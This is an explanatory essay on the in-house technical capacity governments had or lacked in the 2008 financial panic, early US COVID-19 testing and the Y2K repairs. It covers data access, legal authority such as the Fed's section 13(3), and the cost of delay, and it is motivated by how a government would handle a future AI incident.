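# What in-house technical capacity governments needed in past fast-moving crises, and what an AI incident would require

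## The three crises and the capacities they tested

In-house technical capacity is the staff, access to information, powers and plans that a government already has when a technical problem arises. In ordinary times, an agency that lacks one of these can hire someone, commission a study or ask the legislature for a new law. In a crisis, the damage may be done before any of those remedies takes effect, so officials have to choose with what they have. An early decision is a choice made in the first hours to weeks of a crisis, before new laws, budgets or staff can arrive.

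Three episodes show how much can depend on those weeks, or on having years instead: the financial panic of 2008, the first ten weeks of COVID-19 testing in the United States in 2020, and the repair of computers before the year 2000. Artificial intelligence has revived the question of how much a government must have ready in advance, since a serious AI incident could call for a response within hours.

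### The panic, the test and the date

The 2008 panic was a run on large financial firms that had borrowed for short periods to hold assets tied to American house prices. It built up slowly. Hennessey and Lazear (2013), who were White House economic advisers at the time, count a full year of "slow motion" crisis before mid-September 2008. In March of that year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, helped JPMorgan buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. In July the lender IndyMac failed, and within days the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began to fail too. The slow phase ended on 15 September, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers announced its bankruptcy. Congress authorised a rescue fund of up to $700 billion. Swagel (2009), a senior Treasury official throughout the crisis, writes in *The Financial Crisis* that the Treasury meant to use the fund to buy securities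 that had become nearly impossible to sell, but put capital straight into banks instead as things got worse. GAO, Congress's auditor, puts the fund's spending at $443.5 billion and its final cost, after repayments and other income, at $31.1 billion (*Troubled Asset Relief Program*, 2023). Households lost far more, $17 trillion of wealth by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's reckoning, in the longest and deepest recession in generations. The commission, which ran the official inquiry, called the crisis avoidable and policy makers ill prepared for it in its *Conclusions*.

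COVID-19 moved faster. Scientists in China and Australia published the genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, started on a diagnostic test within days. According to the CDC's timeline, the agency reported the first American case on 20 January and began shipping test kits on 5 February. Three days later a public health laboratory in New York reported that the kits gave unreliable results. Until public health laboratories could get the kits to work, the CDC's laboratory was the only one in the country able to test patients' samples, according to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General. The agency had a working kit by late February. On 29 February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises tests,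 let certain laboratories use their own tests before it had finished reviewing them, and on 13 March the president declared a national emergency. The delay mattered because containing the virus depended on finding infected people and isolating them. By mid-March the country almost certainly could no longer contain it. *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States* (Perkins, Cavany and colleagues, 2020) puts local infections by 12 March at about 109,000, against 1,514 reported cases. The estimate ranges from about a thousand to fourteen million, because chance plays a large part in a young epidemic and because estimates of how many people each infected person goes on to infect still varied widely. More than four in five of the simulations produced over 10,000 infections.

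Y2K moved slowly, unlike the other two crises. To save memory, programmers from the 1950s onwards had written years with two digits, so many machines would read 2000 as 1900. By the early 1990s experts were predicting serious failures, and everybody knew the exact deadline. The US government still started late. President Clinton created a council to coordinate the work only in early 1998, and that March GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) warned that at the current pace agencies would not fix all their critical systems in time. In November 1999 the administration reported that repairs were complete on 99 percent of them, according to Dorobek's *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (1999). Some systems still failed, including a defence intelligence satellite system and the wind-shear detectors at major US airports. John Koskinen, who ran the council, lists these failures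 in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, where he also rejects the view, common from New Year's Day onwards, that the danger had never been real. With years to prepare, a government could recruit people, gather information from whole industries and even get a helpful law through Congress, none of which it could do over a weekend in September 2008.

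### Five capacities

An everyday emergency makes the capacities easier to tell apart. Suppose water starts coming through a third-floor ceiling in a large block of flats late on a Sunday night.

*In-house expertise* is technical knowledge held by people the government already employs and can reach the same day. In a block of flats, the caretaker who knows how the pipes run has this kind of knowledge. A more skilled plumber who can't come until Wednesday is no substitute.

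*Data access* is the ability, by legal right or working arrangement, to see information inside the firms, laboratories or systems concerned. The caretaker has it if he can read every flat's water meter and see which one is running at two in the morning. A lack of knowledge and a lack of access are easy to confuse from outside because both leave officials guessing, but they need different remedies, since hiring more caretakers would not help if the building had no meters.

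*Standing authority* is legal power that exists before a crisis and that officials can use without a new law. It is like a lease clause that lets a caretaker enter an absent tenant's flat in an emergency. Such authority counts even if nobody has ever used it, though officials may then hesitate to use it. Lawyers working on the 2008 rescue often faced this situation. A draft Brookings chapter (2018) on the legal side of the rescue, one of whose contributors had been the Treasury's general counsel, describes some of the powers as archaic or long unused and others as never applied before.

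A *prepared plan* is a set of options, legal texts and roles written down, and preferably rehearsed, before they are needed. A simple example is a sheet on a boiler-room door that shows which valve serves which floors and whom to phone. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept a binder on its emergency powers, which insiders called the Doomsday Book. Kuvvet recounts that the bank's officials drew on it for the Bear Stearns rescue.

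*Surge staff* are people whom a government adds during a crisis, by transfer, emergency hiring, contract or a reserve list. In the caretaker example, they are the plumbers from the 24-hour call-out firm. They may do most of the work, but much of their usefulness depends on the caretaker, who has to decide to call them, let them in and tell them where the pipes are.

### The steps of an early decision

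An early decision has six steps, and each draws on the capacities differently.

| Step | In the block of flats | Capacity it uses most |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the signal | A meter shows water running at 2 a.m.; a tenant complains of a wet ceiling | Data access |
| Diagnose it | Is it a burst pipe, an overflowing bath or the roof? | In-house expertise, data access |
| List the options | Close one valve, shut off the whole building, go into the flat above | In-house expertise, prepared plan |
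| Find a lawful one | Check the lease for a right of entry | Standing authority, prepared plan |
| Carry it out | Close the valve, enter the flat, mend the pipe | In-house expertise, surge staff |
| Check the result | Watch the meter and the ceiling until morning | Data access, in-house expertise |

The list resembles ones that emergency services already train on. JESIP's *The Joint Decision Model (JDM)*, guidance for British police, fire and ambulance commanders, sets out a sequence of gathering information, assessing risks, considering powers and policies, identifying options, and then acting and reviewing. The College of Policing's *National decision model* has almost the same sequence and warns that the phases may run together in a fast-moving incident.

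Both models put the law before the options, whereas the table puts the options first. The models' order suits a police commander, whose powers are familiar and cover most of what she might want to do. In a novel crisis, officials who begin with their existing powers may never write down the measure that would work best. If they list it first, they at least learn which powers they lack and what to ask the legislature for. Swagel writes that the Treasury in 2008 lacked the legal authority for some measures that might have helped, and that Congress was reluctant to grant it. Existing law can also take options away. The US health secretary's declaration of a public health emergency on 31 January 2020 triggered a requirement that every COVID test have FDA authorisation, according to the chronology in Brookings' *The federal government's coronavirus actions and failures*.

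If the last step gives a bad result, everyone has to go back to the diagnosis, and each repeat takes time.

### The arithmetic of delay

How much that time costs depends on how the harm grows. Some harms, an epidemic in its early weeks being the standard case, double at a regular interval. If the harm today is H and it doubles every d days, then after t days it is H × 2^(t/d). Now compare two governments that take the same effective action, one of them D days after the other. The later one faces a harm larger by the factor

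2^(D/d).

If harm doubles every three days, a delay of one week multiplies it by about 5, two weeks by about 25, and three weeks by 2^7, or 128. Three weeks passed between the New York laboratory's complaint on 8 February 2020 and the FDA's change of policy on 29 February. Prompt testing would not necessarily have reduced US infections to a 128th of their number, because a test only finds cases and somebody still has to act on them. The multipliers apply to delays in an action that stops the growth.

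Harm grows exponentially with delay, so even small time savings are worthwhile. At a three-day doubling time, each day saved cuts the eventual harm by about a fifth.

The doubling time is in the exponent too, and nobody knows it well early in a crisis. Eleven early studies of COVID-19 put it anywhere from 2.3 to 7.4 days, according to the review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*. A three-week delay multiplies cases by about 560 at the shortest of those doubling times and by about 7 at the longest. In mid-March 2020 the British government's scientific advisers were working with five to seven days. HuffPost UK's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy* argues that it was nearer three, while the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, in his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), estimated in retrospect that it was 3.7 to 4.2. By either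 estimate, the advisers had less time than they thought. A mistake in diagnosis thus leads to delay, because officials who believe the harm is growing slowly see less reason to hurry.

England also offers a rough check on the formula. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths in England* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) found that cases grew by a factor of about 1.21 a day before restrictions took effect, doubling every 3.6 days. At that rate, the formula predicts that a one-week delay multiplies cases by 3.8 and a two-week delay by 14. The paper's simulations gave 3.9 and 15, with about 158,000 confirmed cases by 1 June under the actual timing, 41,000 if measures had started a week earlier, and 10,000 if they had started two weeks earlier. This agreement is weaker support for the formula than it appears, because the paper's model is itself little more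 than exponential growth at a rate that changes over time.

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* uses a fuller model of transmission and gives smaller factors. Locking down one week earlier cuts first-wave deaths in England from 48,600 to 25,600, a factor of 1.9, and locking down one week later raises them to 132,800, a factor of 2.7. Some of the gap is probably because Arnold and colleagues shifted the voluntary distancing of mid-March in time along with the lockdown, while the second model shifted only the lockdown, which came after people had already changed their habits and growth had slowed.

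The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepted a saving of about 23,000 lives (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). UnHerd (2025) said that figure was not credible, citing a meta-analysis that found lockdowns cut COVID deaths by only about 3 percent on average. The arithmetic cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes that the action works.

Not every harm doubles. Even epidemics stop doubling once the virus begins to run out of people to infect, so the formula overstates the harm from very long delays. It doesn't apply to fixed deadlines. An agency that can repair five systems a week needs 80 weeks to repair 400. If it could have started 90 weeks before the deadline, it can delay ten weeks and still finish on time. Delaying another ten weeks leaves 50 systems unrepaired at the deadline. Each further week of delay adds five more, though the agency can make up some of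 the lost time by adding people. GAO's 1998 warning about the current pace was based on this kind of calculation.

A bank run can happen within days or hours, after months in which almost nothing happens. The bank has lent money for years and borrowed it for days, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Lenders who leave early get paid in full while the last ones may not, so once enough lenders expect the others to leave, nearly all of them do. Officials have no doubling time to estimate, the harm does not grow steadily with each day of delay, and they do not know in advance when the firm will fail. About all they can do is prepare while things are quiet. The Treasury did some of this. Swagel writes that the shock of Bear Stearns's collapse in March 2008 led it to prepare emergency options, six months before Lehman failed.

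## What officials could see inside failing firms in 2008

Whether a financial firm survives a run depends on how much cash it can raise immediately and how soon its lenders can demand repayment. Only the firm has those numbers, so outsiders depend on what it must show them. American officials had some view into Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, the three firms that came closest to bringing down the financial system in 2008. They could see the most at Lehman, the one they failed to save, and the least at AIG.

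Supervisors watched *capital* and *liquidity* above all. Capital is what a firm owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses. Liquidity is cash, plus whatever the firm can quickly turn into cash, and it meets demands for repayment. A firm with plenty of capital can still run out of liquidity in a week.

### Bear Stearns

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had legal authority over the investment banks' broking subsidiaries but not over their parent companies. In 2004 it created a voluntary supervision programme for the parent companies, and the five largest investment banks without another main regulator joined. They did so because the European Union would have restricted their business there unless somebody supervised the whole group, and because members could calculate their capital by a method that suited them better.

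The programme had only about 25 staff, with a team of three monitoring each firm, according to *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an SEC Office of Inspector General audit that a senator requested after Bear's collapse. But after two of Bear's hedge funds failed in June 2007, the SEC followed the firm's capital and liquidity daily. The figures looked good, with liquidity rising from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, against a required minimum of $5 billion.

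Bear's cash then fell from about $18 billion on Monday 10 March to about $2 billion on Thursday night, according to Alvarez and Dudley (2018) in *Nonbank Financial Institutions*. Both were senior Federal Reserve officials at the time and are defending decisions they took part in. The run consumed more than three times the SEC's minimum.

The SEC had designed its liquidity test around the wrong kind of run. The test asked whether a firm could last a year without unsecured loans, and assumed that lenders would go on lending against good collateral. Bear borrowed heavily in the repo market, where a firm in effect pawns securities overnight and redeems them the next day. In March 2008 its lenders refused even US Treasury bonds as security, because if Bear failed they would have had to seize the bonds and sell them. Bear's own planners had seen the weakness. By late 2006 they were using a 60-day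 analysis that did not take secured loans for granted. Better data on the size of the pool would not have helped the SEC much, since the number was probably right and the question was wrong. (The inspector general did not recalculate Bear's figures.)

The SEC's staff had also noticed warning signs at Bear. Its holdings of mortgage securities sometimes exceeded its own limits, its assets were about 33 times its capital, and its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities. The finance professor whom the inspector general hired found no sign that the SEC had pressed Bear to raise capital before March 2008. The staff behaved as if they had no mandate to do so while the firm met the minimum ratio. The inspector general did not claim that these lapses caused the collapse, and SEC managers accepted 21 of the audit's 26 recommendations. The day after the audit came out, the SEC's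 chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work" (American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*).

The Federal Reserve, which would have to provide any emergency loan, had no regular access to information about Bear's finances. On the Thursday night the New York Fed sent staff to the firm's offices to go through its books, as its president, Timothy Geithner, told a Senate committee the next month. They had until the markets opened. Officials at several agencies talked by telephone through the night, and on Friday morning the Fed lent Bear enough to reach the weekend, using a power that the next section explains. JPMorgan, the only firm still interested in buying Bear by Sunday, already knew Bear's businesses from the repo market. It almost certainly understood the firm it was buying better than the Fed understood the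 collateral for its loan.

### Lehman Brothers

The Fed then opened a lending facility for investment banks, and any bank that wanted to use it had to report regularly on its finances. Alvarez and Dudley described this as a window the Fed had not had before. Within a day of the Bear sale, teams from the SEC and the New York Fed moved into Lehman, which the heads of all the agencies thought most likely to fail next. Both teams stayed for six months and received a summary of Lehman's liquidity every day.

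The important figure was Lehman's liquidity pool. On 10 September the firm told investors that the pool stood at $42 billion. It had described the assets as free of other claims, but some were already committed to its clearing banks, which settled its trades and lent it money during the day. These banks had been demanding collateral all summer. Lehman put $2 billion on deposit with Citigroup in June, pledged more than $5 billion in securities to JPMorgan soon after, and gave JPMorgan more than $8 billion in cash in the week before the bankruptcy. It kept counting most of these assets in the pool even though it could not freely use them.

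The SEC and the New York Fed each found out part of this. The SEC learned of the Citigroup deposit in June and subtracted it in its own calculations, but let Lehman keep reporting the larger figure publicly. On 20 August the New York Fed's analysts worked out that the pool was $7 billion smaller than reported. They also adjusted their own figures, but did not make sure the SEC knew. The SEC did not grasp the full extent until Friday 12 September, when one of its analysts wrote that about $15 billion was stuck at JPMorgan and another $10 billion at other banks. Lehman filed for bankruptcy the following Monday. The SEC has since replied that it knew earlier of a $5 billion pledge to JPMorgan, and that Lehman had said this did not affect the pool.

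On 7 July the two agencies had signed an agreement to share information, but each had to hand over only what the other requested, and neither could request information it did not know the other had. When the New York Fed asked for two SEC reviews covering all the investment banks, the SEC refused and later explained that the reviews were still drafts.

The clearest warning came from stress tests. In the spring of 2008 the New York Fed devised two, one modelled on the run on Bear Stearns and one on a milder version. Lehman failed both, and would have needed $84 billion more to survive the first and $15 billion more to survive the second. Another test in June, with revised assumptions, again left it $15 billion short. Lehman ran its own test on similar assumptions and passed with $13 billion to spare. No agency appears to have required the firm to do anything as a result.

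Officials gave several explanations afterwards. New York Fed staff said they were at Lehman as a possible lender and that regulating it was the SEC's job. SEC staff said they had little room to remake a firm mid-crisis, and that the firm and its accountants had to decide what figures to publish. Fed officials also thought the SEC had too few people with the right skills. Cox answered that the Fed and the Treasury kept hiring those people. Geithner pointed to a harder problem, that a weak firm selling assets to reduce its risk may reveal how far it has overvalued the rest. Publishing a smaller figure for Lehman's liquidity pool would have carried the same danger, and might have started the run in August.

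Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to examine Lehman's collapse, told a congressional committee that regulators had "acquiesced" and could have "softened" the damage by acting sooner (Courthouse News' *Collapse of Lehman Bros. Examined*). Judging by the public figures, he seems plainly right. It is less clear what stronger action would have achieved, because Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Geithner were already urging Lehman's chief executive, repeatedly and in private, to raise capital or find a buyer. By September the chief executive had raised $6 billion, and Lehman had announced losses of nearly $3 billion over the same period.

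Nobody in government, even those inside the firm, could tell what Lehman's property and mortgage assets were worth. SEC inspectors had found early in 2008 that the group checking the firm's valuations had too few staff, but the SEC never formally gave Lehman the findings. Over the final weekend, Bank of America reviewed Lehman's data and judged that the firm was valuing $60–70 billion of assets well above their likely worth. Barclays put the overvalued assets at $50 billion or more. Both were potential buyers with strong reason to value the assets low, as Alvarez and Dudley concede.

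Officials were also guessing at who would be hurt if Lehman failed. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, was later asked to rate, on a scale of 0 to 100, the damage people had expected. He said some had expected between 1 and 15, while he had expected 90 to 95. He thought the actual damage was "maybe 140".

### AIG

AIG was mainly an insurer, and its insurance companies were supervised by the states, which regulate insurance in America. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks, had primary responsibility for AIG Financial Products, the subsidiary that dealt in derivatives. A large group could end up with such an unlikely supervisor because American regulation followed each company's legal form, and firms had some choice of form.

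The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* traces AIG's extraordinary losses largely to two activities, one in its Financial Products unit and the other involving its insurance companies. Financial Products had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a debt goes bad, many of them on bundles of mortgage debt. The swaps also required AIG to hand over cash as security when the value of that debt fell or when rating agencies downgraded AIG, so AIG could face demands for cash long before any default. AIG was also lending out its insurance companies' bonds in return for cash and putting much of the cash into mortgage securities. When the borrowers returned the bonds and wanted their cash back, AIG could no longer sell the mortgage securities for what it had paid.

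State regulators could examine AIG's bond lending, and the thrift regulator could examine its swaps, but a cash shortage would come from the two together. The Fed supervised neither business, and the reporting it had obtained from investment banks in March did not cover insurers. It learned how bad things were from AIG's managers, who told the New York Fed on Friday 12 September that they were running out of money. Their estimate of what they needed kept rising over the weekend while officials encouraged private lenders to step in. On Tuesday the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion. Federal commitments to AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion, according to GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011).

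Potential private lenders told GAO that more time and information would have helped them. GAO concluded that the government could have sought private money earlier and prepared information for investors as soon as warning signs appeared (Business Insurance's *Bailout of AIG provides lessons for the future* (2011)). That seems reasonable, but it would have required someone to monitor AIG's collateral payments with a rescue in mind, and no federal agency had that job in the summer of 2008.

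The three cases don't show that more access leads to a better outcome. The Fed had one night with Bear's books, four days with AIG's estimates and six months inside Lehman. Over those weekends, what the Fed could legally do and whether a buyer turned up mattered more than access. Access would have been most useful in the months before, if someone had used it to make the firms change.

### The 2009 stress tests

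In February 2009 regulators tried something close to full access at the 19 largest American bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts spent about ten weeks examining them. The 19 included Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had put themselves under the Fed's supervision the previous September.

The regulators wanted to find out how much capital each bank would need if the recession turned out worse than forecasters expected. They wrote a scenario in which unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010 and house prices fell by 22 percent in 2009. Each bank estimated its losses and income for those two years, within ranges of loss rates that the regulators supplied. Examiners checked the estimates against detailed data on the bank's loans, compared banks holding similar loans, and changed figures that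 looked too optimistic. They then worked out how much each bank would have to add up front to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The comparison between banks was new, since the SEC and the New York Fed had mostly been left to argue with each firm about its own numbers.

The regulators published the results for each bank on 7 May. The 19 banks stood to lose about $600 billion over two years, with a loan loss rate of 9.1 percent, higher than in the 1930s. Ten banks needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital, almost half of it for Bank of America. Based on their balance sheets at the end of 2008, they would have needed $185 billion, but asset sales, share conversions and good first-quarter income had already covered the rest.

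Investors reacted well, buying billions of dollars of new shares from Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley within days. By November, all of the ten except GMAC, a car-finance company, had filled their gaps without new Treasury money. In a 2013 speech, Bernanke called the tests a critical turning point because they gave anxious investors credible information about likely losses.

The dates make that claim hard to accept without qualification. The S&P 500 hit bottom on 9 March and had risen by about a third before any stress-test results were released. Over those two months the Fed announced that it would buy up to another $1.15 trillion of bonds, and accounting rule-makers gave banks more freedom in valuing assets that nobody was trading. The Treasury had also promised, when it set out the terms of the tests in February, to supply capital to any of the banks that could not raise it privately. That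 promise made the banks safer to lend to, whatever the examiners found.

In 2010, three New York Fed economists, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, tried to isolate what investors had learned from the announcement of the 2009 bank stress test results. They found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Shares in banks with larger gaps than investors expected fell relative to the others.

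European regulators also published test results, but without a common fund to back them. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July 2010, and the country needed an international rescue that November. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and had to be broken up in October. The European tests were also more lenient than the American ones, so these cases can't show whether the problem was the tests or the lack of a fund. I think the American figures helped because examiners had seen the loans and the Treasury had promised the money, but nobody has managed to separate those effects.

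### The Office of Financial Research

The stress tests examined banks one at a time, so they did not show who owed what to whom across the whole system. Nobody had been able to work that out when Lehman failed. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress gave the job to a new Treasury body, the Office of Financial Research. The office collects and standardises financial data for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which includes the heads of the main regulators. It also promotes a standard identity code for every company that trades in financial markets, so that a regulator can add up one firm's debts across many databases.

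Progress was slow. In the 2025 fiscal year, 17 years after a run in the repo market brought down Bear Stearns, the Office of Financial Research's new data collection added more than $5 trillion of private two-party repo lending to the $7 trillion already visible, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. No regulator had previously been able to see this part of the market.

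By then the office was at risk of closing. A budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have removed all of its funding, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Saved by the Byrd*. The version that became law in July left the office in place, but the Treasury went ahead with deep cuts. Greg Feldberg of the Yale School of Management opposed the cuts in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, arguing that Congress had created the office for periods of rapid financial innovation and uncertainty like the present one.

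| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 (estimate) | Fiscal 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 189 | 72 | 72 |
| of whom in research and analysis | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| of whom in the data centre | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| Spending | $100.5m | $85.5m | $62.0m |

The office says it will keep the research and data centres that the law requires and get support services from the Treasury. It also says artificial intelligence has freed staff for analysis. It answered all of the council's research requests on time in 2025, but it shut down a shared computing platform on which all the council's member agencies were meant to analyse data together. Those agencies include the SEC and the Fed, which in August 2008 were keeping separate estimates of the same liquidity pool.

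The layoffs reached the remaining staff in March 2026 and were due to take effect by mid-May, according to Government Executive (2026). The official who announced them told employees he understood what they were going through because his father had worked at Bear Stearns. Large financial firms pay for the office through fees, so the cuts do not reduce the federal deficit.

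## What the law let officials do in 2008

Officials also needed to know what the law allowed them to do about Lehman, which they could not have learned even from a complete view of its books. A government agency needs a law that permits each step it takes, whereas a private company may do anything the law does not forbid. Swagel says that when academics write that policymakers should "force" banks to do something, their next sentence should cite the section of the US legal code that allows it.

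### The powers on the books

In March 2008 officials had few sections of law to cite as authority for what they did. *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, 2018) goes through them. The three were the senior lawyers at the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, so the chapter is partly a defence of their own advice.

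| Who held the power | What it allowed | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, ordinary lending | Loans to banks at any time, against collateral | Banks could pass on little of the money to affiliated firms |
| Federal Reserve, section 13(3) | Emergency loans to any person or company | Loans only, with security and a special vote |
| Treasury, Exchange Stabilization Fund | Use of about $50 billion to steady the dollar | No explicit power to deal with a financial crisis |
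| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Insuring deposits and closing failed banks | Banks only |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Halting trade on the stock exchanges | No power to lend |
| President | Closing every bank for a "holiday" | No other special financial power |

The FDIC's powers were the strongest. When a bank fails, the agency can take it over, sell it or run it, and pay the depositors. It took over IndyMac when that bank failed in July 2008. The FDIC must normally choose whichever method costs its insurance fund least, but Congress had added a systemic-risk exception that let the agency spend more if a failure threatened the wider financial system.

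Nobody had an equivalent power over an investment bank or an insurance group. If one failed, the only procedure was bankruptcy, in which a court tries to satisfy the firm's creditors and does not weigh the effect on everyone else. No agency could put capital into a financial firm either, as the British, Swiss and French governments could. A loan cannot repair a firm that owes more than it owns, because it adds a debt equal to the cash it provides.

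Even ordinary lending took some legal ingenuity. Banks avoided borrowing from the Fed because it made them look desperate, so in December 2007 the Fed began auctioning loans instead. The law required the Reserve Banks, the Fed's regional arms, to set the interest rate with the Board's approval, but in an auction the rate depends on the bids. The Fed had long used a formula to set the rate on seasonal loans, which mostly went to small banks in farming and holiday areas. Its lawyers justified the auction by treating it as another such formula.

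### Section 13(3) and the missing governor

Officials had only section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act to use for Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG. Congress wrote it in 1932, and during the Depression the Fed used it to lend about $1.5 million to borrowers who included a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer. In 1991, with the 1987 stock market crash in mind, Congress removed a restriction that had kept securities firms from borrowing under the section. The Fed still made no loans under it until 2008.

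A loan had to pass four tests. Circumstances had to be "unusual and exigent", which the Fed judged by the state of the economy, not the borrower's. The Reserve Bank making the loan needed evidence that the borrower could not get enough credit from other banks. At least five of the Board's seven governors had to approve. The loan also had to be guaranteed or backed by collateral "to the satisfaction of" the Reserve Bank.

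The Act did not define satisfactory collateral. The Fed's lawyers concluded that a Reserve Bank must reasonably believe that the borrower will repay in full. They reasoned that Congress had authorised loans, and that money handed over without an expectation of full repayment is partly a gift. The Fed also criticised commercial banks for lending on such terms.

On the evening of Thursday 13 March 2008, Bear Stearns told officials it was about to run out of cash. Geithner told his lawyers to "figure out a way" to lend to it within hours, according to the New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a Yale case study of the loan. Thomas Baxter, his general counsel, took a method from the Doomsday Book, which he had helped to write years before. The Fed would make an ordinary loan to a bank, JPMorgan, which would lend the money on to Bear, an arrangement that on paper needed no emergency vote.

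But JPMorgan would not risk its own money. If Bear defaulted, the loss would fall on the Fed, and all the collateral belonged to Bear. The Board decided that the loan was really to Bear and that it had to use section 13(3), which required five votes. Only four governors were available, because two of the seven seats were vacant and one governor was travelling and out of reach.

The lawyers found the answer in an amendment that Congress had passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under the U.S. Code's *Enumerated powers*, at least two governors must be available, and all who are available must agree. They must find that action is necessary to prevent serious harm to the economy or the financial system, that they have tried every means of reaching the absent governors, and that the matter cannot wait until they succeed. They must also send these findings in writing to the absent governors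 and to the chairmen of two congressional committees. The four governors voted 4–0, and the Federal Reserve (2008) told the public that morning only that the Board had "voted unanimously".

The amendment also required that the Fed be able to demand repayment at any time, so Bear could never have counted on keeping its loan for 28 days. But JPMorgan and Bear both announced a loan of up to 28 days, and Bear's executives thought they had four weeks to find a solution. That evening, Paulson and Geithner told Bear's chief executive that he had until Monday morning.

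By the close of business the Fed had lent $12.9 billion against collateral worth $13.8 billion. JPMorgan had decided how much to lend against each asset, and New York Fed staff reviewed its figures. JPMorgan stood to lose heavily if Bear collapsed that day, but would lose nothing on the loan if its figures were wrong. The legal test depended on the New York Fed being satisfied with the collateral, but after one night with Bear's books, the New York Fed had little basis for challenging JPMorgan's valuation.

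According to Federal Reserve (2008) minutes, all five governors took part on Sunday in authorising a loan of up to $30 billion against a pool of Bear's assets to help JPMorgan buy the firm. Bernanke had wanted the Treasury to cover any loss, but Treasury lawyers said it could not do so without Congress's approval. Paulson wrote a letter of support instead.

### Whether the Fed could have lent to Lehman

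Six months later, the requirement for security became the official explanation for letting Lehman fail. Officials argued that the Fed could lend only against satisfactory security, that security was satisfactory only if the Fed reasonably expected full repayment, and that Lehman needed far more money than its collateral could support. If all three claims are true, a rescue loan would have been illegal. Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he could have saved the firm only by "breaking the law".

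Commentators agree that the Act required security for loans, but disagree about how much freedom the Fed had in judging it. The political scientist Philip Wallach reads the requirement strictly, so that the Fed may lend only against collateral it believes is sound. A reply to him in Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again* argues that Congress gave the Fed broad discretion, and that a broad power is not a vague one. The history slightly favours the reply. An earlier version of the power, meant for a different agency, required loans to be "fully and adequately" secured, but section 13(3) does not include those words. Officials had also accepted some risk of loss before. Geithner later wrote of the first Bear loan that "in reality, we'd be taking some risk".

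The bigger dispute concerns Lehman's finances. On Sunday 14 September the British bank Barclays, the only remaining buyer, said it could not guarantee Lehman's trading debts until Barclays' shareholders voted. The Fed would have had to provide the guarantee in the meantime. Alvarez and colleagues argue that no collateral could safely cover an unlimited guarantee, especially after rival firms had spent the weekend finding losses in Lehman's assets.

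The economist Laurence Ball argues in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016) that the Fed had the authority to lend to Lehman and held back for other reasons.

His case for the authority starts with a worst-case calculation. At the end of August Lehman reported assets of about $600 billion and liabilities of $572 billion. Other firms thought it had overvalued the assets by $15–30 billion, so Ball puts both sides at roughly $570 billion. About $115 billion of the debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year. Suppose every other lender and customer demanded their money at once and Lehman could sell nothing. It would need to borrow

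$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion,

and repaying its secured lenders would free all $570 billion of assets to serve as collateral. On these figures the assets could have been worth a fifth less and still have covered the loan.

Ball thinks Lehman needed much less, about $88 billion, to stay open for some weeks or months. The Fed's lending programme for investment banks made overnight loans, and Ball counts at least $131 billion of Lehman assets that it would have accepted as collateral. After the parent company went bankrupt, the Fed lent Lehman's New York broking subsidiary between $20 billion and $28 billion through that programme.

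Ball's worst case treats Lehman as one borrower with one pool of assets, but the assets were spread among many companies, some of them abroad, and officials would have had to gather and value the collateral in a night. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and whether a loan would have limited the crisis. The doubt about solvency is reasonable, since Ball's own estimates of Lehman's net worth range from minus $2 billion to plus $13 billion. It is weaker as a legal point, because section 13(3) did not then mention solvency. A lender with good collateral can get its money back from an insolvent borrower, though other creditors then recover less.

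Ball's evidence about why the Fed held back is stronger. The Inquiry Commission and the bankruptcy examiner could demand documents, and they collected a large record of officials' discussions before the bankruptcy. Ball found little in it about Lehman's collateral and nothing about section 13(3). Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds", partly because investors had had time to prepare. He did not blame a lack of collateral until 7 October, and later said he regretted the earlier account. The commission asked him in writing for the dollar size of the shortfall, but he did not give it. Baxter testified that the Fed had never seriously considered a loan to the parent company.

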